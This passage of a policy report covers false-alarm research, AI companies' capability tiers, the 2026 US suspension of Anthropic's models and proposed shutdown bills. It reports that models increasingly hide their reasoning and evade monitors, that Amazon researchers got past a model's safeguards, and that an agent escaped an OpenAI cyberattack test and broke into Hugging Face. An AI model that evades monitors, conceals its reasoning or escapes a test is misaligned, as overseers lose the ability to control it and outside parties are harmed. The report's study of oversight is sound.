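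*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured what people did after false alarms. The details are in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation on which the article is based. Students managed a town's roads for sixty simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. The money was play money, but there was a small cash prize. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the students also saw the chance of frost. After exclusions, mainly of students who seemed not to take the task seriously, 354 remained.

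| Advice to salt from | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are expected values, so luck with the weather doesn't affect them. The best policy here was to always salt at 20% or above, which would have cost $920 on average. Students who received only a temperature forecast averaged $1,084.

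Too many false alarms did harm, as the group advised to salt at a 10% or higher chance of freezing made the worst decisions and trusted the forecasts least. But students followed the advice less when the cut-off was 40% than when it was 20% or 30%, perhaps because the decision aid had failed to warn them of eleven freezes. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Showing students the probability of freezing improved their decisions and compliance, and probably their trust. The share of recommendations to salt that were false ranged only from 53% to 68% across the groups, so the test provides little evidence about a system in which nearly all alarms are false.

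Showing people a probability can also make them less cautious. In LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, when the chance of frost was about 17% to 23% and salting was still worth the money, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. AI alerts will often concern low probabilities of very large losses. A developer told that the chance of disaster is 5% might relax, so an agency that publishes the figure should also say how to respond.

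### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter used that variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that a rise of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. They had no data on whether people sheltered, and areas with many false alarms might also differ in ways that the analysis didn't control for.

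In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 households by telephone between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or warning in their county. Where the county's actual false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Households without a family emergency plan had odds about 54% lower. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

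For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 residents of twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local warning records. People who lived with more false alarms were no less likely to report having acted on a warning. People who *believed* false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted, with the odds rising about 1% for each percentage point in the false alarm rate they perceived. More than half of respondents said a false alarm made them more likely to listen next time, although 44% said it made them more critical of warnings.

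### Why the findings differ

People have little idea of the actual false-alarm rate. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated it at 39% on average, when it was about 87% in their counties, and perceived and actual rates were almost uncorrelated. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale. Studies of perceived rates therefore measure something different from studies of actual rates. Participants in the Berlin experiments, by contrast, learned through practice how reliable their alarms were.

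This doesn't explain why the two surveys disagree about the *actual* rate, and the gap between their estimates is probably too large to be chance. The questions may account for some of the gap, since Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific event in the previous few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents also lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, so they had no better local record to compare it with. Lim and colleagues also controlled for how accurate people thought the alerts were, which could hide part of the effect if false alarms discourage people by making alerts seem inaccurate.

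The stakes were also lower in the Berlin laboratory, where a wrong repair cost a few cents, than in a tornado, where a family that ignores a warning may die. Sheltering at home usually takes only minutes, so people may tolerate many false alarms. When obeying an alert is expensive, as it was for American cities that paid police overtime during orange alerts, repeated false alarms are a better reason to stop obeying.

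Explaining a false alarm seems to help, but the evidence is thin. About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% as one that officials should never have issued. Which description people gave did not predict whether they took protective action. LeClerc cites a study in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could see the cause, and another in which most people who had evacuated needlessly for a hurricane would leave again. Equipment faults may do more damage than cautious forecasts. A resident of Carnation, where a warning siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake, said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

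*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed events, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service and, through it, people's willingness to respond. Raising the threshold for warnings to avoid false alarms can therefore do more harm than good. American forecasters raised it for tornadoes in the 2010s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that trading one kind of error for the other would not reduce casualties.

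Officials' fear of false alarms can itself be a problem. In *'Deaf Ears'*, a conference paper on flood and bushfire warnings, Mackie (2016) describes agencies as tempted to delay or play down warnings because the public might tire of them. Based on the tornado evidence, Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure.

### Rare alerts and little feedback

The habits that people form after dozens of alarms might not carry over to AI alerts, although the arithmetic of cut-offs would still apply. The Berlin participants practised on 60 containers in the first experiment and 100 in the later one, then judged another 100 in the main test. Even the residents in Lim and colleagues' surveys lived in counties that averaged about twelve tornado warnings in five years. An official responsible for AI might see one or two serious alerts a year and never learn whether some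 of them were justified, because the restrictions may have prevented the harm.

Suppose an agency raises its alert twice a year and says each alert has a 10% chance of being followed by serious harm, but an outsider suspects the true figure is 30%. Even if the outcome of every alert were clear, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 25 alerts, or more than twelve years of data. Spreading the alerts over several levels leaves even fewer for judging each level.

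With so little experience, people will have to rely on descriptions of the danger. LeClerc notes that people often give a small probability too much weight when someone describes it, and too little when they have lived through repeated false alarms. They might therefore overreact to the first AI alerts and underreact to later ones, even if the evidence was equally good each time.

An agency could get faster feedback by attaching a prediction to each alert that it can check within weeks, such as whether a second team will reproduce the test result or whether outsiders will get past the model's safeguards. The results would show whether the agency's higher alert levels rested on stronger evidence, though not how likely a catastrophe was.

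## Capability tiers set by AI companies

AI companies already use graded systems in their frontier safety policies, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

Anthropic named its original tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. Models in the High tier need safeguards before release, and models in the Critical tier need them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets early-warning marks below them to give staff time to prepare.

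The table compares the biological thresholds. Those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons (CB-1) | Can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons (CB-2) |
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats (High) | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one without human help (Critical) |
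| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None |

These policies have a trigger, a deciding body and pre-planned measures. They are meant mostly for the company's own staff, since crossing a threshold at one developer doesn't oblige any other developer to act. They have little need for a stand-down rule, because a model keeps its abilities for as long as anyone uses it.

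### The first activations, in 2025

Anthropic first used ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME (Perrigo, 2025) that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. In one trial, people who drafted a plan to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety document published with the model.

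OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that one of its Gemini models had reached the early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

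For users, the main change under ASL-3 was the addition of classifiers, smaller AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted partners could ask for looser filters. Anthropic also tightened security around its model weights. Its October 2024 plans, reproduced in Anthropic (2026), included ending permanent access to the weights, requiring several people to approve temporary access, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

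Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it loosened the security requirement shortly before the company had to meet it.

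Raising a tier when nobody can rule out the danger is a sensible rule if the safeguards cost little compared with the possible loss. Anthropic later judged that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. The rule would be much harder to follow if the next tier required halting a product.

### How a model gets its tier

Anthropic described each step of a more recent decision in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. For the lower threshold, CB-1, Anthropic relied partly on automated tests. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but Anthropic intends to drop that test because the results may be weak evidence of whether its designs would work.

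Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross CB-1 and treated it as though it did. For CB-2, the higher threshold, the company relied more on people:

- Experts in biology and chemistry used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.
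- Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

The crop exercise suggests that Mythos 5.1 could replace much expertise. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic had no formula for combining these findings, so it relied on judgement.

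Anthropic relied heavily on this decision when making its next one, on Claude Opus 5.5. In that model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, the company reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 too.

Both models received the CB-1 safeguards, including classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic also chose to add further restrictions to both models on biology research that could serve either medicine or weapons, without declaring CB-2. This in effect created a step between the company's two thresholds, with most of the protection of a higher level, but a government or competitor watching only the official tier would have seen no change.

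Access also depends on the user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has the stronger safeguards, and anyone can use it. Biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Mythos through a vetting programme.

These safeguards also produce false alarms. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a weaker model answered queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this sometimes affected harmless requests, though it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It could do this without lowering the tier,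 much as Indonesian officials could change the evacuation radius at Merapi without changing the alert level.

### How much the tests can show

Anthropic had expected capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. In explaining its February 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the thresholds had mostly failed to do so, because models approached them without clearly passing them. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

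Trials with people are better evidence but take much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

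The trial's result makes it less likely that the models of 2025 gave novices much practical help, and so less likely that the first activations were strictly necessary. It does not rule out a moderate effect, because only about nine people finished. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. Its subjects were novices, so it has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams.

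The evidence for that threshold still consists mostly of exercises with a few experts. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted this reliance on human-intensive evaluations. These evaluations can reveal errors in judgement that an automated test would miss, but they are slow to repeat for every new model, and reviewers' scores can differ greatly.

In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing some of the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. He expects a model to overcome the remaining weaknesses eventually, and doubts that this method would give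 advance warning of the change.

Knowing which test results would trigger the next level matters more for an alert system than for a single release. Without that knowledge, outsiders can't prepare for the next level or tell whether the company has quietly raised the threshold. Anthropic could state before each round of tests what combination of results would count as crossing the threshold, even if it kept the right to override that rule with published reasons.

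Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be disputed even when there is a numerical indicator. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, and one sign it looks for is a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress because of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's reviewers also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

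Both findings can be true, because a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger becomes serious. A public alert tied to the threshold could still mislead people, as WHO's phase 6 did in 2009, if they mistook a capability milestone for a measure of expected harm.

### Harder to monitor

Capability tests depend on models showing what they can do, and safeguards depend on developers noticing misuse or misbehaviour. Both are becoming harder to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. In simulations, recent models also got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. The institute found that no other method could yet fully replace visible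 reasoning.

Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations that its models might be better at covert action than the company believes, and might recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

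If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that safety can't be assumed once they improve. An alert body would need to know how much of a "low" rating came from weak capabilities and how much from working safeguards, because only the safeguards can be expected to hold for the next model. It should also give each rating an expiry date, since a rating based on July's models may be out of date by December.

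### A company that grades itself

Unlike the analysts who set Britain's terrorism threat level, an AI company that raises a model's tier pays for the resulting safeguards itself. It may also lose customers, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss, of which the developer would bear 5%, or $500 million. The safeguard is worthwhile for society if the chance of the loss exceeds 0.5%, but for the developer alone only if it exceeds 10%. A $2 billion pause that prevented the same loss would be worthwhile for society if the chance exceeded 20%, but never for the developer, because the pause would cost more than the developer's share of the loss. Reputation, conscience and the law can all change this calculation, but their influence must be stronger when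 the measure is more expensive.

Anthropic's record roughly fits this pattern. It introduced the affordable ASL-3 safeguards before it had proof they were necessary. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Williams and Freund point out that the older policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

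Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Unclear test results made it hard to persuade others to join in, and the US government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. One company also could not achieve some of the higher-tier safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

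The argument about competitors fits the cost-loss rule. If three rivals will soon release equally dangerous models, one company's pause prevents only a small part of the loss and may not be worth its cost, even to society. The same argument supports a rule that binds all the companies, so Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

They criticized the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They thought the old commitment gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop. The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, in which the company can call the risk unacceptable and explain why it is going ahead anyway. But they doubt that such a report would alarm governments as much as a pause would. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks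 the company has basically given up hard barriers to release and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

A company can also move the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. The May version redefined the threshold for new biological weapons, which Anthropic said was to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and judged it to be below that threshold. In the system card, the company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that it thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

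An earlier definition, from March 2025, covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and Mythos 5 might have met it. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model, and the new requirement that a model be able to replace scarce experts may be a better test of the danger. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, whereas WHO changed its description of a pandemic without notice in 2009. But a public alert level would soon lose its meaning if the body that raised it could redefine it two weeks before a decision.

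Outside review of Anthropic is improving, though the company still controls much of it. METR (2026) reviewed Opus 5.5 unpaid, with ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. By November, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Since April, a trust that oversees Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

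### What the law now requires

Governments have begun to make these voluntary policies mandatory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the European Union, California and New York with those in China, whose guidance grades incidents by severity.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Shortest reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
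| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act | Two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, for a safety incident |

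The EU Code has the most demanding requirements for the tiers themselves. A developer must define them by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A regulator who receives this estimate can prepare for the next level in advance, which was rarely possible with DEFCON or the American colour-coded alerts. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show that it meets the AI Act's duties in some other way.

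SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. They can change the framework but must publish the new version and a justification. The RAISE Act also requires them to publish and implement a framework, including a detailed account of how they test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the commitments it must legally follow.

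All three leave developers to set their own thresholds. The deadlines in the table apply to incidents, so a worrying test result alone would not normally trigger them. American nuclear plants must notify the state within fifteen minutes of declaring an emergency, even if no radiation has escaped. Lawmakers could set a similar deadline, probably of days, for reporting that a model has crossed a capability threshold or that its developer can no longer rule this out. The second condition would matter because developers were in that position in both 2025 activations.

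## The suspension of Anthropic's models and the American shutdown bills

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models for eighteen days without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technology that leave the country. Nobody had reported any harm, but researchers at Amazon had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared what foreign users might do with it.

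### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

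Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also extended access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that officials had approved. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

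On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

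Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to act and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly.

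At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world (Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened next |
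|---|---|
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington reached an impasse |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sued the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick allowed listed organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 |
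| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 |

### How a limit on foreigners became a ban

The order was a partial measure on paper, since American citizens could still use both models. But export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore had to exclude foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad, and it had no reliable way to distinguish them from Americans.

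R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why. People sign up for an AI service with an email address, nobody asks their nationality, and a cheap commercial service can disguise their location. The order also covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices. It took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build a nationality check.

An intermediate alert level can fail in the same way. A government may order what it believes is a moderate step, but if the company can't carry it out, it can comply only by shutting down. The partial lifting on 26 June worked better because Lutnick attached a list of organisations, and Anthropic knew which of its customers were on it.

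### The terms, and the missing explanation

Anthropic obtained the release partly by fixing the reported problem. The company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for a complete shutdown looks weaker, but only Anthropic has described CAISI's view of them in any detail.

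Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by two lawyers, notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

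The government has never published the evidence behind the order. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. One flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tested could produce that demonstration too. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

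Both statements could be true. Amazon's report may have shown only ordinary abilities, while officials worried that the same bypass would give access to much greater ones. Anthropic says the bypass did not do so. Officials could have supported their view by publishing a test in which the bypass produced something that weaker models could not.

The stated legal reason is no clearer. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

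At a House hearing in July, members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, about the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, but when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

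In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members had asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, what would lead it to restore access, and who would decide. These are among the questions that an alert system should settle in advance.

### Stopping first and judging later

The government had a respectable case for acting before the technical argument was over. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a fast, sweeping halt as the conservative choice, because the government stops the possible export first and decides the merits afterwards. In 1980, American bomber crews started their engines on doubtful warnings for much the same reason.

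How long a halt can be justified depends on how fast the evidence improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of access causes an expected loss of 200 if the bypass is dangerous, and that each day of a halt causes a loss of 6. A halt is justified as long as the chance that the bypass is dangerous exceeds 3%. If officials put that chance at 5% on Friday, they should halt access. If weekend tests lower it to 1%, they should restore access on Monday, because another day's halt would cause a loss of 6 to avert an expected loss of 2.

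An order that applies "until further notice" sets no date by which officials must decide whether to continue it. An order that expired after three days unless Lutnick renewed it with a summary of new test results would have stopped Fable 5 just as quickly. By the third renewal, he would probably have had to say more about the evidence than he did.

### Narrower orders the government could have tried

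Commerce had several gentler options, at least if its reading of the law was right.

- **Exemptions from the start.** Lutnick could have written the concessions of 26 June into the first letter. Anthropic's foreign engineers could then have kept working on the repair, and the organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks would have kept it.
- **A later starting time.** A delay of two or three days would have let Anthropic try a temporary fix, although it would also have left the bypass open.
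- **Named countries.** The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. An order limited to them would have matched it more closely. It might have added little, since Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries and a determined user can hide their location.
- **Dangerous answers only.** Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that export law might cover particular outputs, such as those that help with a cyberattack. This would have fitted the evidence best. Fable 5 already had filters for such requests, but the bypass had got past them, so a stopgap filter would have had to block a lot of ordinary programming.

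Rozenshtein also considers an order covering only the model's weights. He thinks this fits the law best, but it would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would have affected foreign employees at Anthropic, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

The other options have the same legal weakness as the order, because the export rules may not cover remote use of software. The export-control bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it. A court that found they did not cover it would probably reject a narrow limit on access as well as a broad one.

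Sanctions law was an alternative, which the president can use only under a declared national emergency of the kind described at the start. One was already in force over foreign threats to American information technology. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this route had an even weaker legal basis, because that emergency order concerned imports and the sanctions statute protects "informational materials".

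The government also had an informal option that required no order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process of this kind, with up to 30 days of government access before a release, and had disclaimed mandatory licensing. It is doubtful that the process is still voluntary after the Anthropic episode. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside it.

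Mayer Brown suggests that, in the longer term, Commerce could publish an export control based on the technical features of the models that worry it. Every developer would then know the threshold. This would be the closest thing in existing export law to a published trigger, but officials would first have to decide what to measure.

### An intrusion during a test

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. It had escaped from a test of how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks, which OpenAI was running, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

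OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening the protections around its training and tests. In September it paused training. A voluntary pause can be sensible, but the company decides when to end it.

In June the government ordered a sweeping halt over a weakness that had led to no known harm. In July a model intruded on another company, and the response Roll Call describes was the developer's own. Under a written scale, officials might still have ranked the two episodes wrongly, but they would have had to explain why the first deserved the stronger measure.

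### Three proposals in Congress

Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, and in November three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act | Senate draft |
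|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A model poses a "serious and immediate danger" | The government judges a model unsafe to release |
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Sponsors' announcement names nobody | Still under negotiation |
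| Steps short of a shutdown | Throttle or suspend the model | Safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties | A duty to design against catastrophic risks |
| Review | Roll Call's summary mentions none | Sponsors promise due process | Challenge in federal court |
| Last known stage | Introduced in the House | Outline, with the text to follow | No published text in mid-September |

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to a graded response. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would add the shutdown capability requirement to the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

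This duty to prepare may matter more than the power to give orders. In June Anthropic could not carry out a partial order because it had never built the means. A company that had rehearsed throttling could at least offer reduced service instead of shutting down completely.

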